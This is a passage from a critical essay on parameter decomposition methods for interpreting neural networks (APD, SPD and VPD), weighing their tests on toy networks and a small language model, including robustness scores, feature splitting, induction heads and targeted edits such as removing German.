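over all subcomponents. Take 6,400 inputs on which each of the 64 circuits is in use 100 times. Kept separate, the circuits cost log₂(101), or about 6.7, per input. Merged into eight, each subcomponent is in use 800 times, and the cost rises to log₂(801), or about 9.6. Separation now wins.

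The case for this formula is weaker than the case for having some penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they arrived at it largely by trial and error, and they then offer an argument from description length. Rounding the numbers in a subcomponent causes a small error each time an input uses it, so a subcomponent used more often needs more digits to keep the total error down. The number of extra digits grows with the logarithm of the frequency. They assume, among other things, that all subcomponents are about equally sensitive to rounding, and the argument concerns how precisely one must store a subcomponent, not how simple its job is. The penalty removes a known fault, but the researchers did not derive it from their idea of a mechanism. It is therefore close to ad hoc in Lakatos's third sense, which covers repairs that work but don't follow from the programme's plan.

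VPD's penalty makes the method easier to refute, because it is lower when two rarely used parts replace one frequently used part, as happens in feature splitting. Suppose that training replaced a genuine subcomponent with two identical copies, each used for half of the inputs. The penalty would fall. But the copies would add up to twice the original, so Δ would have to contain the original's negative, and on any given input the unused copy and Δ would cancel. An adversary could break the decomposition by removing the unused copy or Δ without the other. If each copy had half the strength instead, every input would need both, and the penalty would rise. So only the removal condition prevents VPD from splitting mechanisms. If larger decompositions do not split them, that will be more impressive for VPD than it would have been for SPD, whose loss was not reduced by splitting.

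### How much robustness is enough

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their finished decomposition of the language model against adversaries of increasing strength. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two models assign the same probabilities to the next piece of text and grows as their predictions differ more.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
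| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 entries in its vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps the masked network does worse than that, because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens. The adversary weakens only the leftover Δ and subcomponents that the method has classed as unimportant. This decomposition therefore fails if the condition is that researchers can remove unimportant parts in any combination.

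The researchers agree that it is less robust than they would like and suspect that it could be much more robust. But they argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. Their argument starts from networks that hold more circuits than neurons. On any input most of the circuits are idle, but each idle one still adds a little interference to the output. The interference has no consistent sign, so it mostly cancels and the network works.

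Suppose that the 1,200 small contributions above are interference from 1,200 circuits that really are idle. If an adversary removes all the contributions that are negative on this input, the output moves by 6. A decomposition into the true circuits would fail this test unless it listed all 1,200 as important, and then the description would no longer be short. The example that showed why random masks are too weak a test therefore also shows why an unlimited adversary is too strong. On a single input, one cannot tell whether small cancelling parts are a flaw in the decomposition or ordinary interference.

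Using the same masks on many inputs helps to separate interference from flaws in the decomposition. Interference changes sign from one input to the next, so the removal that moved the output by 6 on one input would typically move it by about 0.2 on another, whereas a flaw would do damage on many inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology by ablating the relevant subcomponents and wants the model to behave normally on everything else. The chosen set would be very unlikely to match the interference on some unrelated text exactly.

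Is this a principled limit, or a retreat after a bad result? The idea of interference is clearly older than the result. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that compute many logical functions with relatively few neurons, but with a small error. The SPD paper already advised researchers to allow for errors of about the size that such interference could cause. Outside the programme, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, July 2025) called interference in the weights a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining a whole model.

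But the early papers underestimated how much damage a bad combination could do. A footnote to the APD paper says that networks of this kind should satisfy the removal condition up to an error of about the size of the interference already in the output. In the example, that would be about 0.1, not 6. The toy case, published in the same paper as the poor scores, therefore corrects the programme's expectation. It is a sound argument that some limit must exist, but it gives no reason to think that the present decomposition has reached that limit.

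Interference is harder to use as an excuse here, because the researchers had already required the adversary to use the same masks for all 128 texts in a batch so that it could not exploit interference on single inputs. The divergence still reached 25.3 and then 40.2. The adversary may still have fitted accidents of the batch, since it could adjust at least 38,912 values and the batch contained only 65,536 positions. Applying the masks to texts that the adversary had not used would test this. If the damage largely disappeared, interference would be a good explanation, but if it persisted, the decomposition would have a systematic flaw. The published scores cannot settle the question, because they come from the same batches on which the adversary tuned its masks.

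Another possible excuse arises from SPD's move to rank-one subcomponents. A mechanism of rank two consists of two subcomponents, and the adversary may remove one while keeping the other. If the two cancel on inputs that do not need the mechanism, removing only one does damage, although removing both would be harmless. APD's full components did not have this problem. Bushnaq and colleagues say they do not know whether it matters much in practice, and suggest grouping subcomponents during training instead of afterwards.

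For now, they propose that a decomposition is robust enough if the removals people would realistically make, on the inputs they care about, are unlikely to cause trouble. This standard is reasonable for editing a model, but it makes the central claim much harder to refute. The original condition covered every combination of removals, so one bad combination was a counterexample. Now a defender can dismiss any bad combination as one that nobody would have tried. Unless someone specifies in advance which removals count, the revision is ad hoc in Lakatos's first sense, because it protects the claim without adding anything testable.

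The programme's reason for the condition suggests how to choose them. Researchers need to combine the parts that explain one input with the parts that explain others, and F1 and F2 failed this test. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future adversaries could concentrate on sums of subcomponents that are important for other inputs in the same batch. A simpler version, without an adversary, would be to take the subcomponents that a text requires, add those required by a few hundred randomly chosen texts, and check whether the prediction changes. Nobody would have selected these additions to match the interference on the first text, so interference should stay small, and a large change in the prediction would count against the decomposition.

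## Predictions tested on small networks with known mechanisms

Researchers first tested parameter decomposition on toy networks with known mechanisms, so that they could check the decompositions against those mechanisms. Braun and colleagues tested APD on three kinds of toy network in January 2025, and three of the same researchers repeated and extended the tests with SPD that June.

These tests are less independent than they sound, because the same people designed the method and worked out the answers. Braun and colleagues regard certain matrices as a network's "ground truth mechanisms" because the matrices add up to its weights, each is simple, and a few of them can replace the whole network on any given input. APD optimises for exactly these properties. Success therefore shows that training can find the decomposition that best meets these requirements, but not that the requirements are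 right. Sharkey told Filan that the researchers also chose k, the average number of components per input, by searching for values that produced the known mechanisms. On Worrall's view of evidence, the results are therefore closer to accommodation than to prediction. A failure would still have been informative, because a method that cannot decompose a network with five inputs is unlikely to work on a language model.

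### Features squeezed through a bottleneck

The simplest test used the toy networks from Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition. Such a network compresses its input x with a matrix W, expands the result with the transpose of the same matrix, and applies a ReLU:

```
output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)
```

One version of the network compressed 5 features into 2 dimensions, and another compressed 40 into 10. An input that contains only the third feature uses only the third column of the weight matrix W, so Braun and colleagues expected one component per column. They scored how closely each column matched its best-matching component in direction and length, with 1 as the ideal for both. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the test with SPD and added versions with an extra matrix in the middle.

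| Toy network | APD: direction, length | SPD: direction, length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an extra matrix | failed | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an extra matrix | failed | 1.000, 1.031 |

APD found nearly the right directions, but its components were 7% to 11% too short. SPD removed this shrinkage. It also needed less tuning, and on the first two networks it gave the same result from different random starting points.

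Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, could not have passed this test because it returns no more parts than the matrix's rank, which is 2 for the smaller network and 10 for the larger. But one can split any matrix into its columns, and if only one feature is present, Wx is one column multiplied by a number. The test therefore shows mainly that training can find a split that exists for any matrix.

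### A linear map that should stay whole

The extra matrix makes the test harder. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix I, which leaves a vector unchanged, between the compression and the expansion. Every input passes through all of I, so a method that looks for mechanisms should not divide it by feature. A 2-by-2 identity matrix has rank two, so it takes two rank-one subcomponents to build it, and there are many ways to choose them:

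```
[ 1  0 ]     [ 1  0 ]   [ 0  0 ]     [ 0.5  0.5 ]   [  0.5  -0.5 ]
[ 0  1 ]  =  [ 0  0 ] + [ 0  1 ]  =  [ 0.5  0.5 ] + [ -0.5   0.5 ]
```

Almost every input needs both pieces, so neither choice is better than the other, and the two pieces together are the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore expected 5 + 2 = 7 subcomponents in the smaller network and 40 + 10 = 50 in the larger. SPD had more subcomponents available, but only the expected number kept any appreciable size.

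This is the best of the toy results, because activation dictionaries would not have led us to expect it. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a transcoder trained on the same linear map could keep lowering its loss by learning more and narrower features. If parameter components proliferated in this way, they would no longer sum to the weights. Sharkey had also described the expected result to Filan in an interview published shortly before the SPD paper, although he thought his colleagues might already have tried the experiment with APD.

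A commenter on the SPD paper doubted that two pieces were the right answer, arguing that if five features pass through the matrix, the important information lies in five small maps, one for each feature. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that the network does the same thing to all five, so there are no separate computations to find. The result supports the method only if one accepts that an explanation should be about mechanisms rather than features.

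### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues also wanted to show that APD can separate computations that share neurons. They trained a network to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, most of them zero at any one time and the rest between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix maps the inputs into 1,000 dimensions. An MLP layer of 50 neurons then adds its output to a copy of its input, and the transpose of the matrix maps the sum to 100 outputs. The copy supplies x, so the neurons only have to compute ReLU(x).

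The obvious solution is to give each of 50 inputs its own neuron and ignore the other 50. The error on an ignored input x is ReLU(x), and its square averages 1/6 if x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The mean squared error over all 100 inputs is therefore 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had an error of about 0.06 and treated all the inputs much alike. It seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, which Braun and colleagues called compressed computation.

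APD was given 130 components because some stop being used during training. For each of the 100 inputs, it found a component that used the same neurons as the network did. Removing half of the components changed the output little if the components for the inputs that were present were kept, and much more if they were removed. Some components also did part of the computation for a second input. In a version with two layers of 25 neurons, APD found components that spanned both layers, but more of them combined the computations for two inputs. The announcement *Attribution-based parameter decomposition* acknowledges that the toy results took a lot of tuning.

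SPD split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per input, without the mixing seen with APD. It also worked on a three-layer network with 102 inputs and 51 neurons, whereas APD had worked poorly on networks with more than two layers. The results for the deeper networks still depended on the random starting point.

The two methods decomposed the matrix that carries the neurons' results to the output differently. APD had split it into about 100 components, one per input. SPD returned 50 subcomponents that were all in use together, which amounts to a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD's answer was wrong, probably because k was badly chosen, but admitted that they had originally been unsure which answer was correct. The mechanism in one of the MLP layer's two matrices was therefore not known beforehand, and if SPD's answer is right, APD's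 wrong decomposition had been counted as a success.

### What the fifty neurons were doing

In June 2025, a team supervised by Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's authors, found a more basic problem with the toy network. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) traced its low error to an accident of the design. Random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions are almost at right angles, but two of them typically overlap by about 0.03. The copy that bypasses the neurons therefore delivers each input together with a little of all the others. The neurons have to correct this mixture as well as compute the ReLUs, so their real target is

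```
ReLU(x) + Mx
```

where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs.

The network's whole advantage came from the additional task, which one would expect to make things harder. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the trained network did no better than the obvious solution. As they increased M from zero, the error at first fell almost linearly. When they continued training a network without the mixture it had been trained with, its error immediately rose to 0.083 or higher. Most of what the neurons read and wrote lay in the 50 dimensions where M has positive eigenvalues, which M scales without reversing. Bhagat and colleagues have not worked out the network's whole solution, which explains the "probably" in their title.

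APD's components may still describe this network's weights correctly, since each input affects the output through several shared neurons. But the result no longer shows that parameter decomposition can separate computations in superposition, which was the purpose of the test. Braun and colleagues derived the expected answer from the task they had set, and APD's components matched it although the network was largely doing something else, so such agreement can be weak evidence of how a network works. They had suspected that the network might not depend on rare inputs as much as theory suggested. But neither decomposition had indicated the mixture, which was found only through an ordinary analysis of the training data.

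SPD's 100 input subcomponents are weak evidence for a further reason, which came up in the same online discussion of the SPD paper. The 100 inputs enter the network along directions v₁ to v₁₀₀ in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and none of these directions is a combination of the others. For each vᵢ there is therefore a reading direction wᵢ that gives 1 for vᵢ and 0 for every other input. For any matrix W, the 100 rank-one pieces

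```
(W vᵢ) wᵢᵀ
```

add up to something that behaves exactly like W on every input the network can receive. As with the columns of the bottleneck network, one piece per input would be available even if W were random. Bushnaq and colleagues accepted the algebra but noted that a trained network might not learn these reading directions perfectly.

They also conceded that the network was "not as great a testbed as we originally hoped". They defended SPD's treatment of the output matrix with the theoretical argument that a network computing in superposition should use the matrix as one linear map, because reading out each result separately would add too much noise. Bushnaq had assumed the opposite until Linda Linsefors corrected him. The argument may be sound, but it has little bearing on this network, which probably does not compute in superposition.

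A fair test of the original claim therefore needs another network. One commenter on the work by Bhagat and colleagues suggested a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily, because the usual squared error lets a network handle half its inputs well and ignore the rest. Networks trained this way, without the bypass, do appear to compute in superposition. A good test would also need a matrix with more mechanisms than its larger dimension. In the discussion of the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged that they had not directly demonstrated such a case in any of their toy networks, though they had seen it in a very small language model.

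### An induction head

Researchers can be surer of a network's mechanisms if they write its weights by hand. Braun and colleagues did this for a small network that computes trigonometric functions and uses gates to switch them on and off. Sharkey told Filan that this network "gave us a lot of grief", because APD's gradient-based attributions worked badly on it. They eventually got APD to work on the network and put the result in an appendix.

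Another option is to choose a mechanism that other researchers have already studied, such as the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If a token (a word or word fragment) has appeared before, the model looks up what followed it and predicts the same again. Filan proposed induction heads as a test of mechanisms rather than features, and Sharkey thought the test should be possible.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025), Christensen and Riggs Smith trained a transformer on sequences of 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 128. A special token appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. The model has two attention layers with one head each, a width of 16, and no MLP layers. It can solve the task only in two steps. The first layer has to move information about the special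 token to the position after it. The second layer has to attend from the final position to that position and copy the token there.

In each attention layer, the query and key matrices determine which position to read from, and the value matrix determines what to carry over. SPD could use up to 100 subcomponents per matrix, but it used 11 in the second layer's value matrix and one in each of the other five matrices. These were needed almost exclusively at the positions where the two-step account requires them. The account also requires the first layer to match each position with the one before it. Christensen and Riggs Smith also tested this by withholding position information from the query of the token after the special one, and that token's attention to the special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

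Nobody had predicted the 11 subcomponents. Christensen and Riggs Smith suggest that a single rank cannot carry enough information to distinguish 128 tokens. This explanation is reasonable but came after the result. The decomposed model also gave almost the same outputs as the original, but its first-layer attention pattern differed by a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. This difference may be harmless, because only one position's attention matters in the first layer, but a single figure for the layer cannot show where the difference is.

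The induction head is a better test than compressed computation because the expected circuit did not come from the theory of parameter decomposition. But Christensen and Riggs Smith stress that it is hard to establish the true mechanisms of even a tiny transformer. Most of their evidence comes from ablations, and training had already selected the subcomponents for surviving ablation.

### A registered prediction that failed

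In none of these experiments did the researchers commit in advance to a result that would count as failure, but Mayner did in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, published in 2026 on Goodfire's site for sharing results. SPD and VPD produce rank-one subcomponents, and researchers must then group the ones that belong to the same mechanism, like the two pieces of the identity matrix. They usually do this by co-activation, grouping subcomponents that are needed for the same inputs. Mayner tested an alternative based on Fisher geometry, which treats two subcomponents as similar if small changes to them would push the network's output in the same direction.

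How the page was produced is unclear. It expands VPD as "variational" parameter decomposition, but Bushnaq and colleagues named the method "adVersarial Parameter Decomposition", and someone who had worked on it would be unlikely to make that mistake. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises an agent that plans and runs experiments and returns the results. The agent may have done some of this work, but this is a guess. The wrong name does not affect the figures, and the averages for the separate groups of networks reproduce the overall scores.

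Mayner predicted that Fisher geometry would recover the known mechanisms better than co-activation and at least as well as K-FAC, a related measure that takes more account of the parameters themselves. He decided beforehand that the hypothesis would be refuted if co-activation matched the known groups and Fisher geometry did not. He tested the predictions on 20 published decompositions (15 made with SPD and five with VPD) of networks with one to three MLP layers. He scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the known mechanisms and about 0 for chance agreement.

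| Way of grouping | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Co-activation | 0.992 |
| K-FAC | 0.248 |
| Random control | −0.001 |
| Fisher geometry | −0.012 |

Fisher geometry did no better than chance and lost to co-activation on every network. Mayner reported this as a refutation.

Co-activation's margin over Fisher geometry is partly due to the networks tested. In a toy network with one mechanism per input feature, a mechanism's subcomponents are all in use exactly when that feature is present, so co-activation alone almost identifies the mechanism. Co-activation's near-perfect score also excludes the output matrices of the VPD networks, which failed a quality check. On a separate set of 27 artificial decompositions, Fisher geometry scored 0.36 and co-activation scored about 0. Mayner does not count this as a win for Fisher geometry, because his rules required a comparison with a version of co-activation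 that works. That rule makes the main comparison fair, but it also means that cases where co-activation fails completely cannot count against it.

Mayner had planned to finish with the 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The plan required the test texts and the texts used for grouping to come from different documents, but the dataset does not record which document a text came from. He therefore reported no verdict on the original question and registered a new one, whether K-FAC or another gradient-based measure, the tangent field, would group the subcomponents better than co-activation. He used the groups to compress the model to various degrees and measured the damage to its predictions on 196 unseen texts, with four repetitions. Compression did more damage with groups based on K-FAC, the tangent field or Fisher geometry than with groups based on co-activation.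 All three also did worse than a control that ignores the direction of the gradients, so the directions did not seem to help.

Tests of specific behaviour gave a similar result. Given the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the model should continue with "her". Keeping only the groups that co-activation had selected for this behaviour restored 99.9% of the model's preference for "her", while the groups from the other two measures restored almost none of it. But removing the co-activation groups also disrupted the model's output on unrelated text more than removing the other groups did. The co-activation groups may have restored so much of the preference partly because they contain subcomponents that are necessary for almost everything the model does.

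In Lakatos's terms, the refuted hypothesis belonged to the protective belt. Mayner kept the subcomponents and the losses that had produced them, and changed only the method of grouping the subcomponents afterwards. The four core premises concern how a network's weights divide into mechanisms, and none implies that subcomponents should be grouped by Fisher geometry. The SPD paper had already proposed grouping by co-activation, and Bushnaq and colleagues rarely grouped subcomponents at all in 2026, because most made sense individually. Researchers could therefore drop the hypothesis without explaining anything away. For the same reason, co-activation's success does little to support the core. The competing measures grouped the same subcomponents, so the comparison could not show whether these were the right pieces. A network whose independently established mechanisms matched no grouping of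 its subcomponents would threaten the core.

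## Predictions tested on language models

Researchers have no known mechanisms to check a language model's decomposition against, so they test predictions that should hold if the subcomponents are mechanisms. Most of these tests have used a four-layer, 67-million-parameter transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed it with VPD in a paper that appeared online in May 2026.

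About 10,000 of VPD's 38,912 subcomponents were still live at the end of training, meaning their average importance over a sample of text was above one millionth. The first layer had 3,709 of these and the second only 848. The 205 subcomponents needed at an average position are about 2% of the live ones.

### How much 205 subcomponents reproduce

Researchers in the programme have assumed since January 2025 that a model needs only a few of its parts to process any one input. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues removed or weakened subcomponents and measured the model's cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. They also converted each loss into "pretraining compute recovered", the share of the original training the model had needed to reach the same loss.

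| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The most direct test is to keep only the subcomponents with an importance above 0, because these are the 205 that a position supposedly needs. This raises the loss by 0.23, so the probability of the correct token is typically about a fifth lower. The remaining model still works as a language model, but it predicts only as well as the original did after 12% of its training.

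Random weakening gives a better figure because it leaves the subcomponents judged unimportant at about half strength on average. Removing them completely does more harm, so together they must still contribute something. Even keeping every subcomponent recovers only 82%, although it leaves out just the leftover Δ, which VPD treats as unnecessary on every input. The loss changes by just 0.01, but late in training even a small improvement takes a lot of computation.

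Bushnaq and colleagues compare these figures with the 10% mentioned earlier for GPT-4, where a dictionary replaced the activations of only one layer. VPD gets a similar or better score while decomposing every layer, which is encouraging. But the comparison is rough, because the models differ greatly in size and the measure depends on how efficiently each was trained.

### More capacity without more parts

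By June 2025 the researchers had argued that parameter decomposition should not suffer from feature splitting, and the VPD paper contains the first direct test of this on a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents (about 19,500 to 156,000). The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This is lower than 10,000 because the count here includes only subcomponents active at least once per million tokens.) Accuracy and the number of subcomponents needed per position also stayed about the same. By contrast, transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 entries used nearly all of them.

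The stable count is the most impressive language-model result, because the training loss does not directly reward it and transcoders behave differently on the same model. The researchers report the same pattern in every other model they have decomposed, including a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

Even if the number of parts is stable, the parts themselves may differ. Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the directions that parts write to, counting two as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of entries had more than one match in the larger one, which suggests that the larger one had split them. For VPD the figure was 2.7%. This lower figure could reflect less splitting, but it could also occur if few subcomponents had any match.

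Another experiment suggests that close matches are uncommon. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD five times from different random starting points, and for each subcomponent they found the most similar one in another run. They did the same for transcoders.

| Parts compared between runs | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 |
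| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |

The figure for whole matrices is lowest because two rank-one matrices are similar only if both their read directions and their write directions are similar. It is still far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. VPD does slightly better than transcoders trained on the final output, which is the fairer comparison because VPD is trained that way too. But if the method recovers parts that belong to the network, separate runs should find much the same ones, and on this evidence they mostly do not.

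Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and that they care more about whether a decomposition is faithful than whether it is unique. They may be right about networks, but then a subcomponent belongs to one acceptable description of the computation, and we can't call it one of the network's mechanisms without qualification. An average could also hide a core of subcomponents that recur in every run, and it would be worth identifying them.

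### Attention that spans several heads

Each attention layer in this model has six heads, and each head has its own slice of the layer's matrices. Researchers have usually studied one head at a time, although heads can share a task. Braun and colleagues argued in January 2025 that a single vector in parameter space can span several layers. If so, it should also be able to span heads.

The model decides how much a head at position t should attend to an earlier position s by computing a score. The query matrix processes the activation x_t, the key matrix processes x_s, and the score measures how well the results align. Since VPD writes both matrices as sums of rank-one pieces, the score also becomes a sum, with one term for each pair of a query piece q and a key piece k:

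```
score = Σ (v_q · x_t) × (u_q · R u_k) × (v_k · x_s)
```

The first and last factors measure how strongly the two positions activate the pieces. R is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the positions, so one can calculate the middle factor from the weights before running the model on any text.

Bushnaq and colleagues did this for the second attention layer, where VPD found 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents. For one pair, the middle factor was large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, in several heads. The pair should therefore make those heads attend to the last few tokens. When they removed the pair's query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect.

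The prediction made from the weights about an intervention was therefore correct. This is stronger evidence than finding that the pair's weights extend over several heads, because a subcomponent covers all six heads by default and nothing in the training pushes it into one of them. The researchers also subtracted only the first pair's term from the score, and attention to recent tokens still disappeared on the prompts they examined. This test isolates the pair, whereas removing the query subcomponent could disrupt other behaviour too. The query subcomponent is the largest in the layer and is important on 97% of tokens. With a different key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation and line breaks, it also directs attention back to the last boundary in the text.

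They found a more selective behaviour in the same layer. One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" appears before the verb, as in "there is a problem". The scores explain this, because a query makes no difference unless an earlier position supplies a matching key, and the two key subcomponents that match this one respond to those words. The mechanism is crude, since a verb late in a text can make the model attend to an unrelated "it" several sentences earlier.

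### Reconstruction against sparsity

A decomposition is more useful if it reproduces the model with fewer active parts. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with per-layer transcoders, cross-layer transcoders or VPD's selected subcomponents, and measured the increase in loss. For a given number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less than either kind of transcoder, and this held for three ways of counting active parts.

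They acknowledge that this comparison was arguably unfair because VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually train on the output of each layer. When they trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's overall lead disappeared, and the results depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's activations or activations that already contained the errors of the transcoders before it.

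| Method | Extra loss with original inputs | Extra loss with errors passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with errors passed on | 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Transcoders beat VPD in the setting they were trained for and fail badly in the other. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating each layer. They say VPD is stable because it uses the network's own weights and because its training masks a random selection of matrices at every step, which exposes it to many kinds of partial replacement. Only the first reason supports the idea that VPD's parts are real mechanisms. Training transcoders on a random mixture of settings could separate the effects of the two.

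VPD also has an advantage in choosing which subcomponents are active. A transcoder selects entries using only the current position's activation, while VPD uses a large network that takes input from every layer and position, including later positions that the language model cannot access. The benefit may be limited, because VPD is trained to match the model's predictions, not the actual next token. Still, a low number of active subcomponents does not reflect the computation used to choose them.

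### Whether the parts are easy to interpret

In intruder detection, a language model acting as judge is given several texts on which a part is active and one on which it is not, and must pick out the odd one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues found that subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder entries and better than entries trained on the final output.

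VPD's score depended heavily on the threshold for counting a subcomponent as active. It was much lower when any importance above 0 counted, and became competitive only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. They defend this by noting that the decomposition reproduces the model almost equally well with or without the weakest subcomponents, at 11.3% and 11.8% of compute recovered. This defence is reasonable, but the test is still weak. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries also did well with an automated judge, so a good score does not show that a decomposition has found anything the network uses. A tie with transcoders also gives no reason to prefer VPD.

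### How the model predicts "her"

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word after "The princess lost". To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues fitted new importances for this one prediction, again using an adversary, and were left with 150 subcomponents. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each influenced the others.

The two largest contributions to "her" came from separate pathways. One starts at "princess", passes through the first MLP layer, and uses the last attention layer to carry something like femaleness to the position of "lost". The other recognises "lost" as a verb and makes a pronoun more likely. Removing the final subcomponent of the first pathway changed the model's top prediction to "his", as expected from this account.

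When the researchers fitted the importances without an adversary, only six subcomponents remained, almost all of them from the same two pathways. These six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the whole model does, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could restore some of the discarded subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six are enough to produce the word but leave out whatever suppresses competing predictions. They suspect that many published circuits have the same defect, because other researchers seldom test them against an adversary.

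This conclusion is uncertain because some of the collapse may be interference, which an adversary working on a single prompt can exploit. The larger set held up much better under attack, with a probability of 0.443, but the researchers had trained it to withstand such attacks.

The same analysis of "The prince lost" left 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the first prompt. The small set for "his" seemed less specific to one gender, which suggested that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something overrides it. The researchers tested this by running the princess prompt with only those subcomponents, and the model predicted "his". They explained only the main pathways for either prompt and did not identify a clear role for most of the 150 subcomponents.

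### Editing emoticons by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, changing its write direction should change that job. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiling face, but rarely on the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one of these with the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A simple rule based on colons alone would not have worked, since most colons are not part of emoticons.

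The hand edit worked, but LoRA, a standard method, worked better when it had enough data. With 10 training examples, LoRA additions to the same matrix disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, they disturbed both less.

The comparison slightly understates what the decomposition contributed, because the researchers used the chosen subcomponent to find the training examples for LoRA. But they say they cherry-picked the task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons. The result shows that some subcomponents can support a precise edit, but not how many.

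### Removing German with one number

Later in 2026, one of the VPD researchers at Goodfire tried to destroy the same model's ability to predict German text while preserving its English. The researcher first adjusted the strengths of 16 subcomponents associated with German. Most of their automatically written labels were about foreign languages in general, and only one was about German alone. The researcher then adjusted only the subcomponent with that label, which meant changing a single number.

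With four tokens of German training text, this edit raised the model's loss on German to that of random guessing, while raising its loss on English by less than 0.1. LoRA needed 32 tokens to do the same. The comparison makes the single-number edit look more data-efficient than it is, because the decomposition and the labels had already used a great deal of German text.

The aim was to preserve everything except German, but the researcher had mistakenly told the AI agent running the experiment to preserve only English. LoRA usually damaged French, Spanish and Italian badly, and so did the edit to 16 subcomponents. The edit to one subcomponent left French and Spanish almost untouched. LoRA still did much more damage than this edit did when the researcher confined it to the matrix that contains the subcomponent, so choosing the right matrix was not enough to prevent it.

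Judging by the labels, the other 15 subcomponents seemed to be causing the damage. This was right for French and Spanish but wrong for Italian, which the single edit also harmed. A closer look showed that the subcomponent was not purely German.

The best edit reversed the subcomponent's sign instead of switching it off, and VPD's training only checks what happens at strengths between 0 and 1. The experiment therefore shows that editing the subcomponent is a good way to control the model's German, but it does not directly test VPD's prediction about removing the subcomponent. We also do not know whether an activation dictionary would have worked as well. When a reader raised this, the researcher answered that there is no obvious equivalent edit, because dictionary features are not pieces of the model's weights. One could instead subtract a "German" direction from the activations, but nobody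 has made that comparison.

### Golf and basketball in GPT-2

In November 2025, before VPD, Christensen and Riggs Smith's *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* applied SPD to GPT-2 small. It used only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and found 96 subcomponents in use. In the first MLP layer, two subcomponents were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name, and one was active only on "Woods".

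Suppressing these directions in the original model made it much less likely to name the right sport, with little effect on its answer for the other athlete or on 100 other facts. After the golf edit, the model could still name Tiger Woods as golf's most famous athlete. This fits earlier findings that language models store a fact separately for each order of recall, in this case from athlete to sport and from sport to athlete.

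With so few sentences, however, most of the network is idle, so training the decomposition can build a new shortcut out of the idle weights and leave the real mechanism unexplained. Christensen and Riggs Smith saw this happen and reduced it by replacing only some of the layers at a time during training. Suppressing the directions in the original model is a useful check for such shortcuts.

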